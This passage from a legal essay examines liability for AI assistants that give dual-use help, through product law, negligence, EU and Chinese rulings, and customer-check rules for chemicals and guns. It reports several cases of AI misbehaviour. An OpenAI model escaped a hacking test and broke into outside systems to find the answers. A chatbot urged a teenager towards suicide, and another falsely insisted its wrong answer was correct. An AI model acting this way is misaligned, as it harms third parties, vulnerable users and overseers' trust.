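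The decision doesn't bind any court, and its facts were unusually favourable to the customer. Air Canada was a deployer describing its own fares to somebody who wanted to buy a ticket. If a general assistant had made the same mistake about Air Canada's policy, its developer could argue more plausibly that it had taken no responsibility for the answer and that Moffatt should have checked with the airline. Neither the English nor the Canadian rule would help the neighbour with the padlocked shed, because he never relied on the assistant's answer and the answer was correct.

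## The case for treating assistants as products

The neighbour who lost his tools gets little help from the first three models. Carrier status would protect the developer from his claim, and so would Section 230 if it applied. A professional owes most duties to the client, who in this case is the thief. The neighbour may do better by suing the developer as a manufacturer. American product law doesn't require any relationship between the maker and the injured person, and Florida, for example, has let injured bystanders sue since 1976. He also wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the company was careless, only that the product had a defect that caused his loss.

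Many people who sue AI companies treat assistants as products. Tone cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, and thinks such lawsuits often rely most heavily on product liability. The approach comes partly from lawsuits against social networks. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let them proceed because their complaint was about the app's design, not about anything a user had posted. Quinn Emanuel suggests that AI developers may now face more risk from claims about design and care than from claims about publishing.

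### What would make an assistant defective

A ladder with one bad weld has a manufacturing defect. If every ladder of that model tips over, the model has a design defect, which is the kind that matters most for assistants.

American courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the other test, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits and usually require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the danger and without which the product is not reasonably safe. Florida's Supreme Court held in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) that claimants there can rely on consumer expectations and don't have to prove an alternative design.

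The consumer expectations test would not help the neighbour much, because people who ask how to open a padlock expect a correct answer. He would have a better chance if he proposed the right alternative design. Suppose again that one padlock question in 100,000 leads to a $2,000 theft, and that the answer is worth a dollar to each honest person. Per 100,000 questions, a model that refused everyone would prevent a $2,000 loss at a cost of about $100,000. A model that refused only when the conversation suggested a plan to steal might stop one thief in four and wrongly turn away 100 honest people. It would save $500 on average and cost $100, so it would be the better design even though most thieves would get past it.

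The neighbour would still have to show that the better design would have stopped this thief. That design would not have stopped him if he had asked only one innocent-looking question, so a product claim over dual-use help is much stronger when the user has revealed his intentions.

In *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, published by the Petrie-Flom Center, Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon propose a similar design for questions about illegal drugs. They want developers to train models to distinguish people seeking safety from people seeking help with a crime. An assistant would explain how to test a drug for fentanyl but not how to make methamphetamine. This works well when the two groups ask different questions, but less well for questions about padlocks, since the owner and the burglar want the same instructions.

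A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable danger. Etkin and Joralemon report that medical disclaimers fell from 26 per cent of AI responses in 2022 to under 1 per cent in 2025. A user who took a dangerous mixture of drugs on an assistant's advice could argue that a warning would have stopped her. A neighbour harmed by a user's deliberate misuse has no such argument, because warnings do little to prevent it.

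Some scholars look for the defect in how the developer built the model. Nina Brown, writing about false statements by chatbots, lists training on data full of falsehoods, preferring sensational content to accurate content, and failing to test the system. For dual-use help, a comparable defect might be releasing a model without testing whether it helps people make weapons. Margot Kaminski, who reviewed Brown's article for Jotwell, isn't sure the product approach will survive the Supreme Court's recent decisions on speech. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court required proof of the speaker's state of mind before a state could punish threats, but strict liability normally ignores the maker's state of mind.

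### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The judge had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true, and no court has tested them at trial.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023, when app stores rated it suitable for children of 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, some of which exchanged romantic and sexual messages with him. He left his basketball team, spent more time alone, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found the phone and told the character that he could "come home"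 to her right away. The character urged him to, and moments later he killed himself.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let her claims for product liability, negligence, deceptive practices and unjust enrichment go forward.

On product liability, Conway distinguished the app from what its characters said. Courts generally don't treat ideas, words or expressions as products, but several have accepted that an app can be one. She cited a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the Lyft app had distracted the driver. Garcia complained that Character.AI did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and programmed its characters to imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product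 as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects like these, but not as far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app".

Google had not released the app, but Conway also let the claims against Google continue. The founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which declined to release it on safety grounds. Garcia alleged that Google then contributed technology and computing power to their new company even though Google's own research had identified the dangers. If that is true, Google could be liable as the maker of a component and for knowingly aiding the company's wrongdoing. Developers that supply models to other businesses could face the same argument.

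The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* finds a great deal of precedent for their claim that courts regularly dismiss negligence and product claims over harmful speech. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she thought the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that they are. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses that she added "at this stage". She did not decide that chatbot output lacks protection, although some commentators say she did.

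Conway relied on Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody* about software that gives users whatever it predicts they will like. Bambauer replies in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* that a film studio may also make a superhero film purely to please its audience, and the film is still speech. That objection seems right, because if chatbot output were not speech, a state could forbid assistants to criticise its governor. Bambauer still agrees with Conway's ruling on product liability, because a claim about missing age checks doesn't depend on what the characters said.

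Conway's boundary may be hard to maintain. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the app's alleged design defects. The same is true of nearly any harmful answer, since a better filter could have blocked it. Tone describes a case where a family blamed Netflix's recommendation software for a girl's suicide after it showed her a series about suicide. The judge rejected that framing because "Without the content, there would be no claim." A claim about missing age checks passes this test fairly easily, since the checks would matter whatever a chatbot discussed with a child. A claim that an assistant should have refused to explain a padlock probably fails it.

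No appeals court will resolve these questions in Garcia's case. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's lawsuit and several others (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

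### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI

Florida has since brought a much broader case against several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a state court on 1 June, has ten counts, four of them under the state's law against unfair and deceptive business practices. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, which means harming the health or comfort of the community. Florida wants damages, court orders and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the consumer law.

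Florida argues its design claim under every available test. It says ordinary consumers don't expect a chatbot to "proactively" suggest self-harm or violence, or to cause addiction and cognitive decline in teenagers. It also argues that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits. It lists human extinction among those dangers and says OpenAI's own leaders consider it possible. Finally, it says OpenAI could have built a safer chatbot. The warning claim covers the same dangers and extends to uses OpenAI never intended.

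The argument about expectations is the most persuasive of these. If ChatGPT raised the subject of violence with someone who had asked about something else, most people would call that a malfunction. But the argument doesn't cover a user who asks a factual question and gets a correct answer. Florida's alternative designs are less persuasive. It proposes a chatbot without the "harm-causing features", but doesn't identify a design that would remove them. It also says OpenAI should have listened to its scientists and kept its safety teams. Ignoring scientists may show that a company was careless, but it is not a feature of the product. This weakness matters less in Florida than elsewhere because of *Aubin*.

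The consumer-law counts may be more useful to the state. Consumer law covers services as well as goods, so Florida could win on those counts even if a court decided that ChatGPT is not a product. Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar, expects the lawsuit to serve as a "plaintiff's playbook" whether or not it succeeds (Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*).

In September a federal judge returned Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman to state court (Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction (Perry (2026), *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). He wants to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).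 A ban on developing models goes far beyond the usual remedy in product liability, which is compensation for people already hurt.

OpenAI has answered the product theory in separate lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports the company's argument that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, though the second point would apply equally to the padlock.

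### Mushrooms, flight charts and a murder manual

Courts dealt with dangerous information long before chatbots. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a couple who were poisoned after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* lost their case against its publisher because the Ninth Circuit distinguished the book as an object from the ideas in it. Tone explains that a reader injured by an exploding binding would have an ordinary product claim. Strict liability for errors in the text, however, would make authors guarantee every fact, and the judges feared that few people would then write about activities such as cutting trees or keeping bees. They also found that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

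The same court had reached the opposite result for aeronautical charts. In 1964 an airliner crashed while approaching Las Vegas, killing all 29 people aboard. The pilots were using a Jeppesen chart that showed the approach from above and from the side. The two drawings appeared to have the same scale, but one covered 15 miles and the other three. Although every number on the chart was correct, the Ninth Circuit accepted in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) that the chart was a defective product. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), it upheld strict liability for another Jeppesen chart, even though the company argued that the mistake was in the government procedure it had illustrated. An AI developer that blamed its training data for an error would be making a similar argument.

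The judges in *Winter* tried to reconcile these results by comparing a chart to a compass, which people use as a tool, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might count as a product if it fails to produce the result for which it was designed. The distinction isn't entirely convincing, because a forager deciding what to eat relies on the guide much as a pilot relies on the chart, and neither can easily check for errors. Still, the cases seem to depend on how much judgement the user is expected to use. Pilots follow a chart within seconds, whereas readers of a guide have to compare its descriptions with what they have found.

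*Rice v. Paladin* (1997) concerned a different kind of claim, aiding and abetting murder. Paladin Press sold *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. In 1993 James Perry followed many of its instructions when he murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and his nurse, Janice Saunders. Horn's former husband had hired him. The families sued Paladin. To get an early ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin conceded that it had intended the book to help criminals and knew they would use it. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment does not protect such deliberate assistance. It also indicated that merely foreseeing misuse would probably not be enough for liability, which protects most publishers of chemistry books. The case settled in 1999, before trial.

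An assistant's explanation of a padlock most resembles the mushroom guide. It conveys general knowledge that the user has to apply to a real lock. Putnam neither wrote nor edited the guide, however, while a developer's model composes the answer, so *Winter* offers little guidance on an author's duties. But courts have been just as unwilling to impose product liability on creators of expressive works, such as the makers of *Dungeons & Dragons*.

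An assistant is more like a chart when people act on its output without evaluating it, as with a calculated drug dose or software that runs as soon as the assistant writes it. Even then, the chart cases help people who received bad information. A working program for breaking into a stranger's computer does what the user wanted, so the stranger would have to point to a different defect, such as a lack of safeguards.

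*Rice* would rarely apply to a general assistant, whose developer publishes rules against misuse and trains the model to refuse. It would apply to a company that sold a model to criminals as a tool for fraud. The case would be harder if a developer knew its model was coaching would-be killers and left it unchanged, because that knowledge is more than foresight but less than what Paladin conceded.

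Tone gives two reasons for not applying product liability to words. Readers can weigh an idea before acting on it, unlike drivers with a stuck accelerator, and speakers can't predict how everyone will use their words. The first reason is weak when people consult an assistant because they lack the knowledge to judge its answer, and it doesn't apply to the neighbour, who never saw the answer. The second is better, though a developer that can read its users' requests often knows more about their plans than an author knows about readers' plans.

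### Whether negligence would work better

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to product liability or a general rule of strict liability, partly because developers receive only a fraction of the benefit from useful help. He also argues that product law would miss some of the harms models cause, because it centres on goods that a company distributes. Tone describes an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from an internal test of its hacking abilities and broke into other organisations' systems to find the test's answers. OpenAI had not sold that model to anyone. The victims could allege that the company ran the test carelessly, but they would have trouble bringing a product liability claim.

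Supporters of strict liability reply that negligence is too hard to prove. Thousands of decisions go into training a model, and an outsider can seldom identify the careless one. A negligence rule also leaves victims to bear whatever harm remains after reasonable precautions, so a developer has less reason to hold back a risky capability. Renee Henson compares AI to other abnormally dangerous activities and wants strict liability for the catastrophic harm it causes. Gabriel Weil, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, would add punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, because no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

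Ramakrishnan accepts that proof is a problem and would borrow a solution from product law. If a new car's steering fails on its first trip, courts may let a jury infer a defect even though nobody can identify the faulty part. He wants a similar rule in negligence. When a model does something much like a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, the claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. His other reform, the wider duty of care for financial and emotional injuries, would apply only where the model behaved much like a serious human wrongdoer.

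These reforms would treat dual-use help quite sensibly. An assistant that coached a user through a murder he had described would be acting like an accomplice, so the victim's family could probably use the new rule. The neighbour would have to prove carelessness in the usual way, because an assistant would not be acting like an accomplice if it answered the padlock question.

Product liability is closer to negligence in practice than the labels suggest. A court that decides whether a safer design was worth its cost is applying nearly the same test that Learned Hand set out for negligence. General strict liability would be a much bigger change, because a developer would pay for harm even if no better design existed.

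Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. A test that reveals a danger may become evidence that the company knew about it. Strict liability would reduce this problem, since claimants would not need to prove what the company knew, but the test could still help them prove causation. He concludes that courts alone are not enough, and wants government bodies or independent experts to make sure developers look for risks before anyone gets hurt.

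### A product in Europe and a service in Hangzhou

The European Union has settled by legislation whether software is a product, which American courts are still arguing about. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software even if customers only reach it over the internet, so it should apply to ChatGPT as well as to a program on a disc. Claimants don't have to prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, given its reasonably foreseeable use.

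The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A developer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. But it remains responsible for defects that arise after release while it still controls the software, for example through updates.

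This approach is limited because the definition of a product excludes information. The EU's Court of Justice had already reached a similar conclusion in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a severe skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, much as the Ninth Circuit had held for the mushroom guide.

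A claimant could try to avoid this problem by arguing that the defect was a broken safety filter, not the information that got through it. That argument resembles Conway's reasoning in *Garcia*, and European courts have not yet decided whether it works. Even if it does, it would probably not help the neighbour, because the directive compensates for death, injury, psychological harm, lost or corrupted data, and damaged or destroyed property, and a stolen drill is usually neither damaged nor destroyed.

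The Hangzhou Internet Court in China chose the opposite label. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked an AI app about a university and received false information about its campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot's reply still stated that the information was correct and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the company for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in a ruling that became public in January 2026, and neither side appealed. It held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise for the company, because a chatbot is not a legal person and the company had not authorised the promise.

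The court classified generative AI as a service, so Liang had to prove fault. It reasoned that such a service has no single defined use or workable quality standard, that its answers are not usually very dangerous, and that the company has limited control over each one. The court considered the company's warnings and its use of common methods to improve accuracy to be reasonable care. Liang also failed to prove actual loss.

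Liang would probably have lost under the European directive too, because the false statement about a campus was information and caused no injury or property damage. The two systems would differ more if a malfunction injured someone, because a European claimant would not have to prove fault. The Hangzhou court said that providers have a strict duty to screen out content that the law prohibits, but need only take reasonable steps to make other answers accurate. Instructions for making a bomb could fall under the strict duty, but a correct explanation of a padlock probably would not.

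## Customer checks in chemical and firearms supply

Product liability mostly applies after someone has been injured, but governments step in earlier for a few kinds of goods. Sellers of these goods must identify the buyer, keep a record and often report suspicious orders. Supporters see these customer checks as a compromise between a common carrier's duty to serve nearly everyone and a ban. Honest buyers give up a little time and privacy so that there is a record that may identify dishonest ones.

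Legislators mostly reserve customer checks for goods that could do far more damage than an ordinary tool, such as guns and the ingredients of explosives, or that are used in a particular illegal trade, such as the ingredients of drugs. A hardware shop can sell a crowbar to a stranger without asking his name, although burglars use crowbars.

### A drug ingredient from an American wholesaler

Some chemicals used to make illegal drugs are also used in perfumes, dyes and medicines. US law divides the ones it regulates into two lists. List I contains those most important for making illegal drugs, and List II contains common industrial chemicals such as acetone. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add a chemical if it publishes a proposal at least 30 days beforehand, so the lists can change as illegal drug makers change their methods.

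Suppose a new perfume company orders a fragrance ingredient that is on List I. The wholesaler, which must already be registered with the DEA, must check that the company exists and seems genuine. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Records and Reports of Listed Chemicals and Certain Machines* suggests ways to do this, such as looking in the telephone directory or asking the local Chamber of Commerce. The DEA's one-page notice *Proof of Identity (Know Your Customer)* (2023) adds online searches, social media and checks on the company's licence and location.

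The wholesaler must also know which employee may place orders, and it keeps that person's signature or password on file. It can update the list of authorised buyers once a year instead of asking at every order. Private individuals and anyone paying in cash must sign and show a driver's licence and one other form of identification.

The record of the sale includes both parties' names and contact details, the date, the chemical, the quantity, how the goods travelled and what identification the buyer used. The wholesaler keeps the record for two years, and the DEA can inspect it. If an unusual amount of goods disappears on the way to a domestic customer, the wholesaler must report the loss, even if a common carrier was carrying them at the time.

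If a customer orders an extraordinary quantity or uses an unusual method of payment, the wholesaler must also tell the DEA as soon as it can, preferably before completing the sale, and send a written report within 15 days. The U.S. Code's *Regulation of listed chemicals and certain machines* prohibits sales without the DEA's approval to anyone the agency has already warned the wholesaler about. For other suspicious orders, the statute requires a report but lets the wholesaler decide whether to sell. However, under a separate provision, supplying a List I chemical with reasonable cause to believe that someone will make illegal drugs with it carries up to 20 years in prison.

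The ordinary record doesn't have to include the perfume company's reason for buying the chemical. American law mainly requires sellers to check identity, and purpose matters only if something looks wrong. That keeps the burden low, but a criminal with a genuine business and a normal-sized order would probably attract little attention.

Congress applied the same approach to cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which shops must keep behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. For most purchases the buyer must show photo identification and sign a logbook, and a shop may not sell one person more than 3.6 grams a day. The law limits the use of the logbook to enforcing these rules and recalling unsafe products. A shop that gives logbook information to the police in good faith is immune from civil claims over the disclosure, unless it was grossly negligent or committed intentional misconduct.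 The immunity doesn't cover claims by people later harmed by the drugs.

The rules can apply to companies that see themselves as mere intermediaries. Sellers of pill presses have similar duties to identify buyers and report sales. In 2024 eBay agreed to pay $59 million, without admitting liability, to settle the US government's allegations that it had ignored these duties when people sold pill presses on its site.

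### Explosives ingredients in the European Union and Britain

The buyer's purpose matters more under European law. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) restricts some chemicals that people could misuse to make explosives and makes others reportable. Members of the public may not buy or possess restricted chemicals above set concentrations unless their country licenses them to. Anyone can buy reportable chemicals, such as acetone, but the seller must report suspicious purchases.

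A hobbyist who restores furniture might want a strong bleach that is on the restricted list. If his country offers licences, the authority considers whether he needs the product, whether a weaker one would do, how he will store it and whether he has a criminal record anywhere in the EU. It must refuse him if it has reasonable grounds to doubt his purpose. A licence lasts for up to three years. When he buys the bleach, the shop checks the licence against his identification and writes the amount on it. Some countries may not offer licences, and the regulation doesn't allow them for certain chemicals, so a hobbyist with a good reason may be unable to buy the product.

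A professional restorer doesn't need a licence. She shows identification, gives her trade and business details, and states what she will use the bleach for. The shop must judge whether that use fits her trade. After checking her, it can skip these questions for a year unless she orders something significantly different. The shop keeps the information for 18 months.

A customer can lie about their purpose to a chemical supplier as easily as to an AI assistant, but the supplier can compare the claim with other evidence. It can check the restorer's registration number and delivery address, and whether a workshop of her size would use the amount of bleach she ordered. Someone pretending to be a restorer would have to make all of these fit the story.

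The seller must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious, even if the customer left without buying anything. Online marketplaces must report too. The regulation lists warning signs, including customers who can't plausibly explain what they want the chemical for, won't show identification or insist on paying large amounts in cash. The seller may refuse a suspicious order but, as in the United States, doesn't always have to. For reportable chemicals, this is close to Justice Field's rule in the nitroglycerine case, that a carrier needs to ask questions only if something looks wrong, except that the seller must also tell the authorities.

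The European Commission is revising the regulation to fix shortcomings found in an evaluation, and may extend it to other chemicals that terrorists could use, according to *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)* on Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation. Consultation closed in June 2025, and the site still listed the revision as in preparation in January 2026.

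Britain has a similar system for explosives ingredients and poisons. The Home Office's *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons* (2024) sets out the steps for a sale to a member of the public. The shopkeeper asks for the licence and photo identification, then checks that the photo matches the customer, that the identification number matches the one on the licence, and that the licence covers the substance, strength and volume. The shopkeeper records the sale on the back of the licence. If something isn't right, the shopkeeper should refuse the sale and report it. Only a pharmacist, or someone working under a pharmacist's supervision, can sell regulated poisons to the public.

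Selling a regulated substance to a member of the public without checking for a licence can lead to two years in prison. Failing to report a suspicious transaction can lead to up to three months in prison in England and Wales. Home Office guidance tells sellers to report a transaction if they aren't sure whether it is suspicious, and lists nervousness among the warning signs. A shopkeeper therefore has little reason not to report a shy but innocent customer. Some of these details may be out of date, because the current version of the guidance, *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons* (2026), reflects changed requirements for every substance under the Poisons Act.

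### The lapsed programme for American chemical plants

Checking buyers does little good if someone can steal the chemicals from the factory. From 2007 the US government ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards for sites that held dangerous quantities of chemicals. By 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites out of roughly 45,000 that handled hazardous chemicals. Each site had to write a security plan, and federal inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. Staff and unescorted visitors with access to sensitive areas had to pass a check against the government's terrorist watchlist.

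The programme ended because Congress did not renew it. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate (Axios, 2023). The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* explains that the agency can no longer inspect sites under the programme or make them follow their security plans, and offers voluntary help instead.

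The programme had still not returned when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published *Chemical Security* in September 2026. When the programme lapsed, it was continuously vetting about 500,000 people for roughly $500,000 a year. Companies can't do this vetting themselves because the government doesn't give them access to the watchlist. GAO recommended a voluntary vetting scheme, but the Department of Homeland Security did not agree. Meanwhile, the number of CISA staff available for work on chemical sites had fallen from 214 to 52 in a year.

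Officials and industry representatives told GAO that losing the vetting was their most serious security problem. Their statements are evidence of what people in the industry fear, but they don't measure how much the danger has grown. CISA has not assessed the effects of ending the programme, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could readily review. The lapse does show that even willing private companies can't run every kind of customer or staff check alone.

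### Buying a gun from a licensed dealer

Gun dealers depend even more on a government database. Anyone in the business of selling guns in the United States needs a federal licence. A customer buying a pistol from a licensed shop shows government photo identification and fills in Form 4473. She gives her name, address and date of birth, and states whether she is the actual buyer and whether she has a felony conviction or belongs to another group that can't legally own guns. Knowingly giving a false answer is a crime.

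The dealer sends the buyer's details to the National Instant Criminal Background Check System, which the FBI runs, or in some states to a state agency. Most answers come within minutes. The dealer then may complete the sale, must refuse it, or must wait while an examiner looks for missing records.

If the dealer has no final answer after three business days, federal law allows but doesn't require him to complete the sale, and some states make him wait longer. Congress set the three-day limit so that the government could not block lawful purchases by working slowly. In 2022, Congress extended the limit to up to ten business days for buyers under 21 if the first search suggests a disqualifying juvenile record.

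The risk of this rule became clear in 2015. Dylann Roof tried to buy a pistol in South Carolina that April, and an FBI examiner failed to find the record of a drug offence that should have stopped the sale. The dealer followed the federal rules, waiting the three days before selling him the gun. In June, Roof murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The US government agreed in 2021 to pay $88 million to survivors and victims' families over the failed background check.

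A European licensing authority can't make the same mistake through delay alone, because a hobbyist can't buy restricted chemicals until he has a licence. This rule protects third parties better but gives the authority more power over honest buyers. Congress had another reason to favour the buyer, since the US Constitution protects a right to keep guns but no similar right to keep restricted chemicals.

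After the sale, the dealer records the pistol's serial number. A 2022 federal rule required dealers to keep Form 4473 for as long as they stay in business. The FBI must destroy an approved buyer's identifying details within 24 hours, because Congress has long opposed a national register of gun owners. Police who find a gun at a crime scene therefore have to trace it from the manufacturer to the dealer, and then to the form that identifies the buyer.

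A dealer must also report thefts, and must tell the authorities when one customer buys two or more handguns within five business days. But federal law gives him no general duty to report a suspicious customer, so he can turn away someone who seems to be planning a murder without reporting it. A European shop that refuses a suspicious order for explosives ingredients must report it within 24 hours.

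### False buyers and private sellers

Gun buyers must state whether they are the actual buyer because a background check is useless if it is run on the wrong person. In a straw purchase, someone buys a gun for another person while claiming to be the real buyer. In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), a former police officer had bought a pistol for his uncle and stated on the form that he was buying it for himself. Although the uncle could legally have bought the gun, the Supreme Court upheld Abramski's conviction 5–4 because his answer prevented the dealer from checking the person who would get it. Congress made straw purchasing a separate crime in 2022, with a maximum sentence of 15 years in most cases.

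Federal law doesn't require a person who occasionally sells guns from a personal collection to have a licence or request a background check, but it does prohibit selling to anyone the seller has reasonable cause to believe can't legally own a gun. Radcliffe Haughton found such a seller through Armslist. Roughly 20 states require checks on at least some private sales.

Miller, Hepburn and Azrael surveyed gun owners in 2015 and found that about 22 per cent of those who had acquired a gun in the previous two years had done so without a background check. The survey relied on people's memories, and some may not have realised that a dealer had run a check. It also provides little information about criminals, who are unlikely to answer questions about how they got their guns.

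### Immunity and its exceptions

Gun sellers have both duties and broad immunity from lawsuits, while chemical suppliers have duties but little such protection. Starting in the late 1990s, dozens of American cities sued gun companies, arguing that the companies supplied criminals through careless dealers. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most civil claims against manufacturers and sellers for harm that results from someone else's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun.

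One exception is for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a dangerous thing to someone the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. Courts had long applied this rule to people who lent their car to a drunk friend. Under the Act, the exception applies only if the buyer was likely to use the gun in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of injury, and then did so.

*Delana v. CED Sales* (2016) shows how specific a warning to a seller can be. In 2012 Janet Delana telephoned a Missouri gun shop, told the manager that her daughter was severely mentally ill, and begged him not to sell her a gun. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a pistol, and she killed her father with it that day. The Missouri Supreme Court held that the Act barred Delana's ordinary negligence claim but not her claim for negligent entrustment. The shop later settled for $2.2 million. An approved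 background check would not have defeated the entrustment claim, because the shop had information that the database lacked.

The Act also allows claims against a company that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. A straw sale can meet this test if the dealer knew the buyer was purchasing the gun for someone else. In 2009 Julius Burton, who was 18 and too young to buy a handgun from a dealer, pointed out the pistol he wanted in a Wisconsin shop, and an older man bought it for him. Burton later shot two Milwaukee police officers, who survived. In 2015 a jury ordered the shop, Badger Guns, to pay the officers nearly $6 million.

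The reach of this exception depends on which laws count. In 2019 Connecticut's highest court held that the state's general law against unfair trade practices counts. The ruling let families of victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting argue that Remington had promoted its rifle for illegal violence, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. Mexico's government tried to use the same exception against gun makers and lost in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025).

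The Act also allows claims over defective guns. But if somebody deliberately fired the gun while committing a crime, the Act treats the crime as the only legal cause of the injury. A person shot by a robber therefore can't argue that the manufacturer should have designed a gun that only its owner could fire.

Supporters of the Act say a dealer who has done every required check should not have to pay for a stranger's crime. Even winning a lawsuit can ruin a small shop. This argument is reasonable for the dealer who sold Roof his pistol, but less convincing for a manufacturer that sells only to wholesalers, since it gets the same immunity without having to check the final buyer.

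The immunity also weakens a dealer's reason to do more than the law requires. A dealer might notice that police keep tracing guns back to customers who buy in bulk. Ordinary negligence law would encourage him to ask more questions, but under the Act he may be immune from suit if he broke no law and no particular buyer gave him cause for concern. The bargain works well only if legislators have chosen the right checks and keep them up to date.

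The main differences between the four systems are as follows.

| | US drug ingredients | EU explosives ingredients | UK explosives ingredients and poisons | US gun dealers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Sale of a listed chemical, often above a set amount | Sale of a restricted chemical; suspicion for reportable ones | Sale of a regulated substance; suspicion for reportable ones | Transfer by a licensed dealer to an unlicensed buyer |
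| **Check** | Identity, and whether a business is genuine | Licence for the public; identity, trade and purpose for professionals | Licence and photo identification for the public; trade for professionals buying explosives ingredients | Photo identification, Form 4473 and background check |
| **Refusal** | Required for people the DEA has flagged, unless it approves | Required if the public lack a licence; allowed if purpose is doubtful | Required without a valid licence | Required if the check fails or the dealer has reason to think the buyer is barred |
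| **Record** | Two years | 18 months | Entry on the licence; 18 months for professionals buying explosives ingredients | Form kept while the business lasts, under the 2022 rule |
| **Report** | As soon as possible, then in writing within 15 days | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Multiple handgun sales and thefts, but not suspicious buyers in general |
| **Maximum penalty** | 20 years for knowingly supplying illegal drug making with a List I chemical | Set by each country | Two years for a sale to the public without checking for a licence | 15 years for knowingly selling to a barred person |
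| **Protection from suit** | Narrow, for sharing medicine logbooks with police | None in the regulation | No general immunity | Broad, with exceptions |

### Evidence from the drug trade

The most striking evidence that controlling drug ingredients can work comes from 1995, when the DEA shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the ingredients for methamphetamine made in the United States. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compares prices, hospital records and arrests before and after the shutdown, mainly in California.

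The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, admissions for drug treatment by 35 per cent, and use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests came close to theirs within 18 months. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially even while the drug was scarce.

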